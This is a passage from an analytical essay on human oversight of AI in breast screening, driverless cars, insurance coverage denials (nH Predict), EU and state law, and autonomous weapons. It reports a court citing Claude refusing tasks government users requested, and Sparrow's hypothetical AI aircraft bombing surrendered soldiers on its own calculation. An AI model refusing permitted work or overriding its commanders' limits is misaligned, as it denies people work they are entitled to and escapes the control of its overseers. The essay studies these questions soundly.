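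Finally, the comparison with people has to be fair. MASAI assigned women at random, and the Córdoba trial used both methods on the same women. Driving has no equivalent, so its human benchmark depends on estimates and adjustments that a company may be tempted to choose in its own favour. The comparison should also be with the people who would otherwise do the job. Using a rested specialist as the benchmark understates the AI's advantage if the real alternative is a tired one at the end of a long list, while using the average driver overstates it if the alternative is a professional.

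Uber's test programme met few of these conditions in 2018. Its software was still under development, and nobody had shown that it drove as well as a person. The tests needed an operator who could really control the car, and Uber should have given that person more support. The conditions therefore rule out some uses of AI and allow others, which a fixed requirement for a human cannot do.

### Rare failures behind a good average

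A system with a good average safety record may still fail badly in rare cases. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Almost any human driver would have stayed put. Cruise had earlier published figures showing that, in their first million driverless miles, its cars crashed less often than human drivers. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks of the accident, and General Motors later stopped funding the taxi service.

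Crash rates can also miss dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone, such as driving past a school bus that has stopped to let children on or off. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars had done this.

The cancers that Copenhagen's screening AI rated as low risk were all ones a radiologist could recognise by comparing the scan with an older one. An AI that misses one kind of cancer will miss it in every clinic that uses the software, whereas two radiologists are less likely to share exactly the same weakness. MASAI's results are somewhat reassuring, since the AI group's higher sensitivity held across ages and levels of breast density, but an update could introduce a new weakness. Lång and colleagues plan to store the trial's mammograms so that researchers can run later versions of the software on them and check the results against the known outcomes.

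This objection is a good reason to introduce such systems gradually, investigate each serious failure and keep the power to withdraw them, but a weaker reason to require a human in every case. Human drivers also fail in rare and terrible ways, such as falling asleep at high speed, and the average includes those failures too. The Cruise car's mistake should count heavily against that car, but it would be odd to prefer more deaths simply because people caused them in familiar ways. Past averages are, however, a poor guide to failures that could hit a whole fleet or every clinic on the same day, so the operator needs a tested way of stopping the system and enough people to take over urgent work.

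### Radiologists who see fewer ordinary scans

Those people will need the skill to take over, and the case for AI-only reading is weakest on this point. In MASAI's interim analysis, about one scan in 164 in the AI group led to a cancer diagnosis. If nobody had read the scans that scored 1 to 7, radiologists would have found cancer in about one in 39 of the scans they read. Seeing many more cancers per hour might help them learn what cancer looks like. But they would also see far fewer normal scans, and readers who lose their sense of the normal range may call back too many healthy women.

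Radiologists could also get less practice overall. One who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would read about 1,800 if the AI cleared as large a share as it did in Córdoba, unless the programme cut its staff and gave each remaining reader more. In MASAI, 12 of the 16 radiologists read at least 5,000 a year, and only those with more than two years' experience could read alone. The trial's results therefore depended on radiologists who had trained under the old system. Lång and colleagues accept that the results may not apply where most readers are less experienced.

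No trial has measured whether radiologists lose skill when AI clears the normal scans. Studies of endoscopists have had conflicting results on whether unaided skill declines, and endoscopists still perform every examination. But a screening programme can provide practice more easily than most workplaces because it has an archive of old mammograms with known results. A trainee could read several hundred of them, mostly normal, and find out immediately which cancers they had missed. In ordinary work, they might not learn this for two years, if ever. Experienced readers could do the same for a few hours each month, with the AI switched off.

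This practice would use some of the time that the AI saves, and hospitals under pressure may be tempted to skip it. Programmes should budget for it before they stop reading low-risk scans. England has time to test such arrangements. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that nearly 700,000 women will take part over three years. The researchers could also test the radiologists without AI at the start and end of the trial to learn whether the radiologists' own skill had changed.

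## Legal duties to keep a human decision-maker

Screening programmes and taxi companies have reduced human control where they could measure the results. Lawmakers, by contrast, have more often required a person to make the decision. A company can formally comply by having a doctor approve whatever the software suggests, and outsiders may struggle to tell whether the doctor really decided. That question is central to a dispute over American nursing-home care.

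### Frances Walter's 16.6 days

Medicare is the US government's health insurance, mainly for people over 65. More than 31 million of its members have Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays a private insurer to provide their benefits. An insurer that spends less on care can keep more of the money, within limits. Nursing-home care after a hospital stay is expensive, and traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days of it.

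Many insurers hire the company naviHealth to manage this care. Its software, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with records of 6 million earlier patients to estimate how long the patient will need to stay. In *Finalist*, a collection of their articles for the health news site STAT, Ross and Herman (2023) used court filings and confidential company documents to follow what happened to some of these patients.

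In June 2019 Frances Walter, an 85-year-old woman from Wisconsin, was in a nursing home with a shattered shoulder. An algorithm called nH Predict estimated that she could leave after 16.6 days. Reviewers at naviHealth repeatedly recorded that figure when they assessed whether she still qualified for coverage. One of the company's medical directors also cited it when stating that she had recovered enough to lose coverage. Two days later, on the 17th day, her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying. According to her medical notes from that month, her pain was at the top of the scale. She lived alone and could not dress, use the toilet or push a walker without help.

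More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that Walter was owed thousands of dollars for more than three weeks of treatment. By then she had spent her life savings and enrolled in Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes, and she died in December 2022.

The medical director gave nH Predict's estimate as a reason even though Walter's notes contradicted it, which suggests that the director simply followed the software. The date the payments stopped is weaker evidence, because if nH Predict is accurate, many patients will be ready to leave on about the day it predicts, and a careful doctor will agree. Christine Huberty, a lawyer for Wisconsin patients, described a similar conflict to the Senate HELP Committee. The software predicted that a man called Jim would need between 14.2 and 17.8 days, while his doctors and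 therapists recommended 30 days of therapy. He received a denial on day 16. Huberty's clients come to her because they have lost coverage, so their cases cannot show how often this happens.

naviHealth also hasn't published any study of how accurate nH Predict is. Ziad Obermeyer, a doctor who researches bias in algorithms, told Ross and Herman that length of stay "is not some biological variable". Some earlier patients went home because their families could look after them or because they could no longer pay, so an estimate based on their stays partly reflects what they could afford.

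### The 1% target

UnitedHealth Group, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, bought naviHealth in May 2020, about a year after Walter's case. Case managers at naviHealth are therapists and nurses who collect a patient's records, run nH Predict and recommend more care or a denial. According to internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained, the company required them in 2022 to keep their patients' total days in nursing homes within 3% of the software's estimates. In 2023 the target fell to less than 1%, or less than one extra day for every 100 predicted.

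Walter needed more than three weeks beyond her estimate. Under the 2023 target, one patient like her would use up the extra days allowed for about 127 patients with the same estimate, unless others left early. Some did leave early, and the target was also easier to meet because it included patients who soon returned to hospital or chose to recover at home. One case manager had 27 patients at the time and had recently had 40.

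Former case managers said they risked discipline or dismissal if they missed the target. One of them, Amber Lynch, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including this one, and for filing documents late. In their *Complaint* (2023), patients and families suing UnitedHealth allege that the company set the target to limit its employees' discretion to depart from the software's prediction.

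UnitedHealth told STAT it was false that naviHealth encouraged employees to use a tool to deny care. It said the target was one of several measures, was based on company-wide data, and was not applied by managers to individual patients. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that only medical directors, who are licensed physicians, can refuse coverage on medical grounds, and that they do so without relying on nH Predict. Case managers, whom the company calls care coordinators, can approve care but cannot refuse it. naviHealth employs about 2,000 of them and about 122 medical directors.

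This division is sensible in principle because it requires a doctor only for the decision that can hurt the patient, but the software could still affect the outcome through timing. UnitedHealth acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help schedule reviews of patients' stays. Ross and Herman reported that naviHealth told coordinators to time these reviews so that patients could leave on the exact day predicted. A patient whose case is reviewed on day 17 can lose coverage that day, even if the doctor never looks at the estimate. Someone has to schedule the reviews, and a forecast also helps staff arrange care at home. When a patient's own doctors expect a longer recovery, holding the first review later than the software suggests would reduce the risk to the patient.

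### Where the lawsuit stands

The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022 and whose family sued in November 2023. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025). Two contract claims survived. UnitedHealth's policy documents had told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about their care, so the plaintiffs can argue that the company broke this promise if software made those decisions instead.

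The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgement. The company must also disclose how it evaluated and paid the relevant staff and what its internal AI Review Board did, but it can withhold the source code. The order mentions a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth in 2019. The software, a stricter company policy, or both could have caused that rise.

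On 1 September 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota let UnitedHealth amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts (*Scheduling Order*, 2026). In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed three days later, UnitedHealth Group denied nearly all the allegations and pointed out that the court had not certified a class, which the plaintiffs need to sue on behalf of other members. The court has not yet decided whether nH Predict replaced doctors.

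News stories about the UnitedHealth lawsuit often mention a 90% error rate. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* explains that the figure comes from the plaintiffs, who say that patients won about 90% of their appeals but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Patients with the strongest cases are probably the most likely to appeal, so the error rate among all denials could be much lower. It could still be high, because sick, elderly patients may give up on good cases.

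### Nominal review and the moral crumple zone

The evidence is mixed on whether naviHealth's medical directors had the time, information, skill and authority needed for a real review. They are doctors who receive eight to twelve weeks of training, so they should have the skill. They can also see the patient's records, but this helps only if they read them. In 2021, when staff complained that one doctor kept overturning their recommendations for more care, a supervisor told them the doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager told STAT that the company was unaware of such complaints and that it trains its doctors to read every document in a case.

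The case managers often spoke to patients directly and knew them better than the medical directors did. They could recommend more days, but if the former employees are right, they had a target that discouraged this, and the doctor who made the decision may not have read what they wrote.

According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, a lawsuit against another insurer, Cigna, alleges that a system called PxDx let the company's doctors refuse claims in batches, at about one a second. Cigna is contesting the case. If the allegation is true, a licensed doctor approved every refusal without having time to read the file. Members asked a California court in October 2026 to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people (Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*).

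Nominal review also affects who gets the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish developed the idea of a moral crumple zone from accidents such as the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France flight 447. She argued that in both cases people blamed the operators for failures that the system's design had helped to cause. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the system and the company behind it, because the operator takes the blame.

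Amber Lynch was in something like this position. Patients told her that she was going to cut their funding, and some relatives screamed at her. She answered that she was only a messenger because the medical director would decide. UnitedHealth likewise argues in its defence that a doctor makes each refusal, so by its account any wrong refusal was a doctor's mistake.

The medical directors, though, had more chance to intervene than the Tempe operator, who had about a second to act once she looked up. A doctor with a patient's file can read it and approve more care. How much blame the doctors deserve depends on how many files they had to review and what happened to those who often disagreed with the software. So far, the lawsuit names only the companies as defendants.

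### California's law and similar ones

A California law passed in 2024, often called the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect on 1 January 2025. It covers health plans and insurers that use AI or other software to help decide whether care is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make that decision, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. The software must also use information about the individual patient, not just group data, and state regulators can inspect it.

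Several states passed similar laws in 2025. Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each medical denial personally and use independent judgement. Maryland copied much of California's approach. Nebraska's law, which took effect in January 2026, forbids insurers to use AI as the sole basis for a denial. The Texas law is stricter in one respect, because it bars an automated system from making a denial decision even in part.

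These laws probably would not have helped Frances Walter, who lived in Wisconsin and had a Medicare Advantage plan. Tunheim's ruling suggests that federal law would override a state's rules on how such a plan decides what to cover, so even a Californian with a plan like hers might not benefit. The state laws matter more for people with other kinds of private insurance.

If California's law had applied to Walter, the insurer could have claimed to meet its central requirement, because a medical director had reviewed her case. She would have had a better argument under the duty to consider her own circumstances, since her notes contradicted the software's estimate. But she already had that argument under *Fox v. Bowen*, a 1987 case in which a judge ruled that nursing-home patients had a right to an individual assessment of their need for daily physical therapy. The Texas wording comes closest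 to what happened to Walter, because the director cited the estimate as part of the reason for refusing. A doctor who wanted to avoid trouble under such a law could leave the estimate out of the notes.

Federal rules have also become stricter since her case. Since 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to base their decisions on the individual patient's circumstances, and the agency that runs Medicare told STAT that a predicted length of stay alone cannot justify ending care. A Columbia Law Review note, *AI-Generated Denials*, argues that this is not enough and that the government should require more disclosure from insurers and make appeals easier. It recounts the case of Carol Clemens, another plaintiff in the Minnesota suit, as her side describes it. In December 2023, her insurer rejected her appeal one day after she made it. She went home in early January, fell three days later and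 suffered a severe brain bleed.

Easier appeals would address Walter's problem more directly than another rule about who decides. Walter was right under the law at the time, but she waited more than a year for a judge to say so and spent her savings in the meantime. Appeals don't protect patients reliably, however. KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* describes a UnitedHealthcare patient who lost her first two appeals. Neither her denial notice nor her nH Predict report had mentioned her surgical wound, which needed daily dressing changes.

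A doctor's decision may be wrong even without an algorithm. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by federal health inspectors, looked at requests for admission to nursing homes in June 2024. The 19 insurers it covered denied 12% of them. Patients appealed 18% of those denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the ones appealed, which is at least 17% of all the denials. For naviHealth's denials, the reversal rate on appeal was 97%.

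Those figures cover requests for prior authorization and do not measure nH Predict. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* defines prior authorization as a check, made before the patient receives a service, on whether the plan covers it. UnitedHealth says that its coordinators stopped using nH Predict for these checks in May 2023 and that its medical directors never relied on it to refuse requests. If that is true, naviHealth's doctors refused these requests without the software. Almost all of the refusals that patients challenged were reversed, a problem that a law dealing only with AI would not address.

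### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act takes a broader approach than the American state laws. Article 14 applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants, deciding who gets public benefits or identifying people by their faces. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The safeguards have to suit the system's risks, how much it does by itself and where people use it. As far as is appropriate, the overseer must be able to:

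- understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, and notice when it malfunctions;
- doubt the output, by staying aware of automation bias;
- override the system, by disregarding or reversing its output or by deciding not to use it in a particular case;
- stop it, with a button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Doubt is the hardest of these to create through design. Training may not be enough either, since planted errors still misled doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI.

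Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. If each of them wrongly accepted 10% of false matches, and their mistakes were independent, both would accept only 1%. But the software selects people who look alike, so both checkers may well make the same mistake. EU or national law can waive the second check for police, border, migration and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate. These authorities are the most likely users of such systems, so the exception could weaken the rule considerably.

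Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody has said exactly how to do this or who the person should be. According to McClune, many companies use someone who worked for them before, such as a senior employee they let go who now supervises the software as a contractor.

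These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them that year. Most companies now have until December 2027, as McClune notes. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the new date is August 2028, so hospitals have longer to prepare than employers do.

A European version of nH Predict would probably be high-risk if an insurer used it to decide on public health benefits on behalf of the state. For private health insurance, the Act's list of high-risk uses mentions only risk assessment and pricing. Where Article 14 did apply, reviewers would have to be able to disregard the software's estimate, which naviHealth's medical directors were already formally allowed to do. The deployer's duty under Article 26 might achieve more, because a regulator could argue that an employee who risks dismissal for departing from the software's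 estimates lacks the authority that the article requires. But the Act sets no minimum time per case and does not mention performance targets, so regulators and courts would have to decide how far that argument applies.

### Green's argument against oversight duties

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks such laws can make things worse. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that call for human oversight. Green argues first that the evidence suggests people cannot do what these policies require. They follow bad advice and reject good advice, as experiments with doctors have also found. Second, he argues that a promise of human oversight makes it easier to adopt an algorithm that people would otherwise reject. An agency can answer every complaint about the software's accuracy by saying that a person makes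 the final decision, and that person then gets the blame if something goes wrong.

Green would require an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that using one is appropriate at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and approve or reject it. Under this proposal, naviHealth would have had to publish how accurate nH Predict's estimates were and show that its doctors could spot the wrong ones.

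One reply is that the first step is too sweeping. Radiologists with AI support found more cancers in the Swedish screening trial than two radiologists without it, so people can work well with software in some arrangements. Gaube and colleagues also propose that organisations divide the work of oversight, so that it does not depend on one person catching each error as it happens. They share part of Green's worry, warning that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm.

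Defenders of the AI Act can add that Article 14 is only one of several requirements. Providers of high-risk systems must also manage risks, check their data and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, so having a human overseer does not excuse a bad system. The text of the law supports this argument, but companies may still treat the overseer as the cheapest safeguard and spend less on the others.

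Human reviewers may also do more than catch errors. A family may tell a reviewer that nobody at home can give the patient intravenous antibiotics, which an estimate based on similar patients might not take into account. The patient can also question the reviewer. Green's point about ability still applies, because a reviewer with two minutes per case has no time to listen to patients or their families.

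Courts can address some nominal review by asking how much weight the human gave to the software. European data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision when a bank draws strongly on it, even though the bank formally makes the choice. A similar test would have suited Walter's case, because it would have covered what the director relied on, not just whether a doctor took part.

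On balance, Green's argument is convincing against laws that require only a human signature, but weaker against a duty that requires an organisation to prove that its reviewers can change the outcome and sometimes do. Whether Article 14 becomes such a duty depends on the evidence regulators demand.

### Evidence that a review is real

A regulator, a court or the organisation itself could look for four kinds of evidence:

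- *Time per case.* Software can record how long a reviewer had a file open. Reading 300 pages at 20 seconds a page takes 100 minutes, so a reviewer who closed such a file after five minutes did not read it. A long time is weaker evidence, since the reviewer may have gone for lunch.
- *Independent information.* The reviewer needs the patient's records and the treating doctor's opinion as well as the software's output. Recording a judgement before seeing that output did not make doctors more accurate in the heart-sound experiment, but it does leave a record of what the reviewer thought alone. Reviewers should also do the work themselves. McClune mentions a report that several contractors lost their jobs grading OpenAI's answers because they had used AI to do it.
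- *Override rates.* An organisation should count how often reviewers depart from the software, and in which direction. If they shorten predicted stays but never extend them, something is probably wrong. The overall rate says little unless someone also checks whether the overrides were right.
- *No penalty for disagreement.* Pay, workload and dismissals should not depend on how closely a reviewer matches the software. A target of staying within 1% of its estimates fails this test, even if managers use several other measures as well.

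Companies can manipulate some of these measures once they know a regulator is watching. A reviewer can leave files open, or override the software when little is at stake. Appeals are harder to fake, but most patients never make one. The regulator could therefore ask independent doctors to decide a random sample of cases again, including refusals that nobody appealed, without telling them the insurer's decisions. With a sample of 400 refusals, the regulator could estimate the share those doctors would have approved, with a margin of error of about five percentage points.

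That would require better records than the government now has. HHS OIG recommended that the Medicare agency regularly collect data on each request, including which contractor handled it.

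## Human judgement over lethal force

Human judgement before a weapon is fired matters more than it does before an insurer refuses a claim, because mistakes are harder to discover afterwards. An appeal can show that an insurer's refusal was wrong, as Frances Walter's did. The people killed in a mistaken air strike cannot appeal, and the army that ordered it often cannot reach the site to see whom it killed.

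### Selecting a target and proposing one

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. It does not have to use AI. The Phalanx gun, which American warships have carried since 1980, can find and shoot incoming missiles by itself while a sailor supervises, an arrangement known as having a human "on the loop". The Israeli Harpy drone circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into it without anyone's approval.

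Other systems only propose targets. Software may search phone records, satellite images and drone video to produce a list of buildings or people to attack, but it cannot attack any of them until a person approves, so a human is at least formally in the loop.

Some weapons are hard to classify as autonomous or not. An automatic United Nations transcript from September 2026 records how the chair of a group of government experts in Geneva made the distinction. If the people planning an attack have picked out a particular formation, they have selected the target, even if the weapon carries out the rest of the attack. If they have only named a class of objects and the weapon selects which ones to hit, it is autonomous. On this reading, a drone sent to destroy the six tanks that a scout has just seen at a bridge is not autonomous, but the same drone would be autonomous if sent to destroy any tank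 it finds in a valley.

### Contextual judgement and the law of war

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and to take feasible precautions. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". No formula settles that comparison. Destroying a bridge may bring a large military advantage on the day an army needs to retreat across it and almost none a week later. A soldier who surrenders immediately stops being a lawful target, even though their appearance has not changed.

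People who want human control argue that only a person can judge whether a target is lawful, and that they must do so close to the moment of attack. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that becomes a lawful target when it carries troops, but stops being one when it goes back to carrying civilians. The ICRC, the Red Cross body that promotes the law of war, would therefore let autonomous weapons attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people, because it finds it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which they would not risk killing civilians or soldiers who were wounded or surrendering.

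An attack can also be lawful and still seem wrong to the person making it. Wood and Rebera (2026) argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that a targeting system may correctly identify an enemy soldier but miss the reasons not to shoot. They think people recognise such reasons through experience and character, which no programmer can reduce to rules. The philosopher Michael Walzer collected such cases from soldiers' memoirs. In one, from the First World War, the poet Robert Graves saw through his rifle sights that a German soldier was taking a bath, and did not want to shoot him. Graves handed the rifle to a sergeant, who shot the man. The story is good evidence that people respond to more than the rules, but it gives little reason to think their responses reliably protect anyone.

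Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, based the best-known reply on how badly people behave in war. His paper *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) cites a 2006 survey of troops in Iraq by the US Army's medical department. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect, and 55% of soldiers and 40% of marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant.

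Arkin thinks a robot could eventually do better. It would not need to shoot first to protect itself, so it could wait when unsure. It would feel no anger or panic, and it could combine information from more sensors than a person can follow. It could also avoid the human tendency to read new evidence as confirming what one already fears. Arkin's example of this tendency is the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. The crew believed a fighter was diving towards them, although the ship's own equipment showed the aircraft climbing. Arkin designed an "ethical governor", software that blocks a robot from firing unless both the law of war and the robot's orders permit the shot.

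Arkin does not claim that such robots exist, and has supported a moratorium until they can match human soldiers. So the disagreement is partly about evidence, which is much harder to collect than for breast screening or taxis. Armies keep their test results secret, the enemy changes tactics to fool the sensors, and often nobody counts the dead accurately. A weapon that performs well in a desert exercise may do badly in a crowded town. Arkin's case is strongest against targets such as a missile over open sea, because people react too slowly and there are few civilians to mistake for the target.

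Two of Arkin's points are also weaker than they seem. A drone pilot thousands of miles away doesn't need to shoot first either, so an army can get much of the benefit of a fearless robot while still requiring human approval. And a government that wants to massacre civilians would be unlikely to install the ethical governor. Human soldiers sometimes refuse such orders, but a robot would do whatever its owner had programmed it to do.

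### Sparrow's responsibility gap

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow set out the argument from responsibility in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an aircraft run by a sophisticated AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI identifies them correctly but bombs them anyway, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. Someone should stand trial for a war crime, and Sparrow considers who that could be.

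The programmers may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong people, in which case the army accepted the risk. The programmers also built it to learn and choose for itself, so they could not have foreseen this choice. The commander sent the aircraft out but did not choose the target, and the more freedom the machine has, the less fair it is to treat its choices as the commander's own. The machine cannot take the blame because it cannot suffer, so punishment would mean nothing to it. Sparrow compares it to a child soldier, who acts with some independence but is not fully responsible. Since a just war requires that someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths, Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is wrong.

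People usually reply that commanders and makers can be held responsible for these deaths. A commander who releases a weapon without knowing what it will attack has acted recklessly, whatever the weapon then does. Military law has long held officers responsible for crimes by subordinates they should have controlled, even though those subordinates make their own choices. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the government experts in Geneva, would have states affirm that they and individuals remain responsible, since responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines".

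A declaration like that assigns responsibility but doesn't make the assignment fair, which was Sparrow's worry. The commander could become a moral crumple zone, while the weapon's makers may escape liability. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that contractors are generally not liable for design defects in military equipment if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractors warned of the dangers they knew about. Criminal courts usually require intent or knowledge, so a careful commander whose weapon failed in a way nobody foresaw would probably go free.

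But that commander might also go unpunished after an ordinary accident. A guided bomb with a broken fin can kill a family without anyone having committed a crime, and few people conclude that guided bombs are immoral. Sparrow's premise therefore seems too strong if it requires a guilty person for each wrongful death. It does support a limit on weapons whose behaviour the commander cannot foresee. A commander can reasonably answer for what a drone hits when it is sent against radars in a small area for twenty minutes, but could hardly do so if it searched for people across a province for a week and changed its criteria as it learned.

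States can also owe compensation when no individual is guilty. A government investigation and compensation may matter more to a victim's family than the trial of a junior officer, though neither is common in wartime.

### Dignity

In a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator on unlawful killings, argued that a person should make each decision to kill and bear the moral weight of it. He thought this should hold even if an autonomous weapon obeyed the law perfectly and its commander accepted full responsibility. He reasoned that a machine matching a body against a target profile cannot grasp that it is ending a life, so it treats its victim as an object. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, argued similarly in 2012 that killing is justified only if somebody has considered whether to do it.

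Critics answer that the victim is no better off if a person does the killing. A shell fired from ten miles away tears people apart as horribly as a robot would, and the gunner never sees them. Some soldiers also kill out of hatred, or laugh about it afterwards, which is a worse insult to the victim than being killed by a machine that feels nothing. If machines killed fewer civilians, a civilian asked in advance would have good reason to prefer them.

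A defender can say that dignity concerns how the killers treat the victim, whether or not the victim feels any difference. With the shell, an officer decided that the people at that place should be attacked, whereas with an autonomous weapon, an officer decided that anyone in a certain area who matched a certain profile should be. These decisions differ, but less than talk of machines "deciding who lives and dies" suggests, and the difference shrinks as the area and the profile become more specific.

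The dignity argument is most convincing where a person has a right to individual consideration. The ICRC points out that weapons built for war may end up with the police, who under human rights law may use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. An officer facing a man with a knife has to consider whether he could be talked down. The argument has little force against using the Phalanx gun to shoot down missiles, because missiles have no dignity. It therefore supports the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people better than it supports a ban on all autonomous weapons.

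### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The United States permits autonomous weapons. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before they enter service. They check, among other things, that realistic tests have shown that the weapon works as intended and that operators can understand it. Lawyers must also review the weapon.

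The standard does not require a human to approve individual strikes ("in the loop") or always be able to call them back ("on the loop"). In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the American government explained that "appropriate" is a flexible term, and that judgement over the use of force need not mean manual control of the weapon. A commander may exercise that judgement by deciding when, where and against what to launch.

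The directive also exempts operator-supervised systems from the senior review if they defend a base or a ship against attacks too fast for people to respond to. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review for other weapons in cases of urgent military need. The Pentagon can also change the directive without asking Congress, because it is the Pentagon's own policy.

NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes a presidential memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. That period ended in September, and public reporting does not make clear whether a new policy has replaced the 2023 one. The report also revealed that the military had revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. The revised doctrine envisages moving from systems in which humans initiate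 actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and accepts that the speed of future war may require complete autonomy. It also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This assurance goes further than the directive requires, but it describes current practice without committing the department to continue it. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed the command in October and that an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for establishing it by 2 December.

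### Anthropic's terms and the Pentagon's

Because the directive allows autonomous weapons, a company that sells AI to the Pentagon "for all lawful uses" may have its product used in one. The Pentagon asked Anthropic for those terms. Anthropic's model, Claude, already ran on classified networks and had supported operations in Iran, and the company refused only two uses, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When the negotiations failed, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026, under two separate laws.

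Anthropic holds that AI is not yet reliable enough to use force without a human making the final decision. Hegseth argued that the company's restrictions could cause a military operation to fail. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, as saying that soldiers will sleep better knowing no private company can "insert their opinions in the chain of command".

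The courts have split over the designations. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck one down, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on the company and an order that would have stopped military contractors from doing any business with it. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas noted for the majority that Anthropic had trained restrictions into Claude, and that these had already stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. He concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had written the law to counter threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that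 was open about its product's limits.

Together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but do not let it punish Anthropic more widely. After the September decision, Anthropic said it was considering options including review by the full appeals court, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

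Neither ruling depended on whether Claude could be trusted to choose targets. The Pentagon has a reasonable point about authority, since voters can remove a government but not a software company's directors. It also has a point about danger, because a defensive weapon that doesn't fire can get soldiers killed. But a supplier that thinks its product is unsafe for some purpose would normally warn the customer and refuse to sell it for that purpose, and the customer can buy from someone else. Anthropic's argument about reliability, like the radiologist Mohammed Suhail's objection to AI-only reading, will no longer apply if the software becomes good enough, but the company's stated view that humans should make the final decision might still apply.

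### The weapons conference in Geneva

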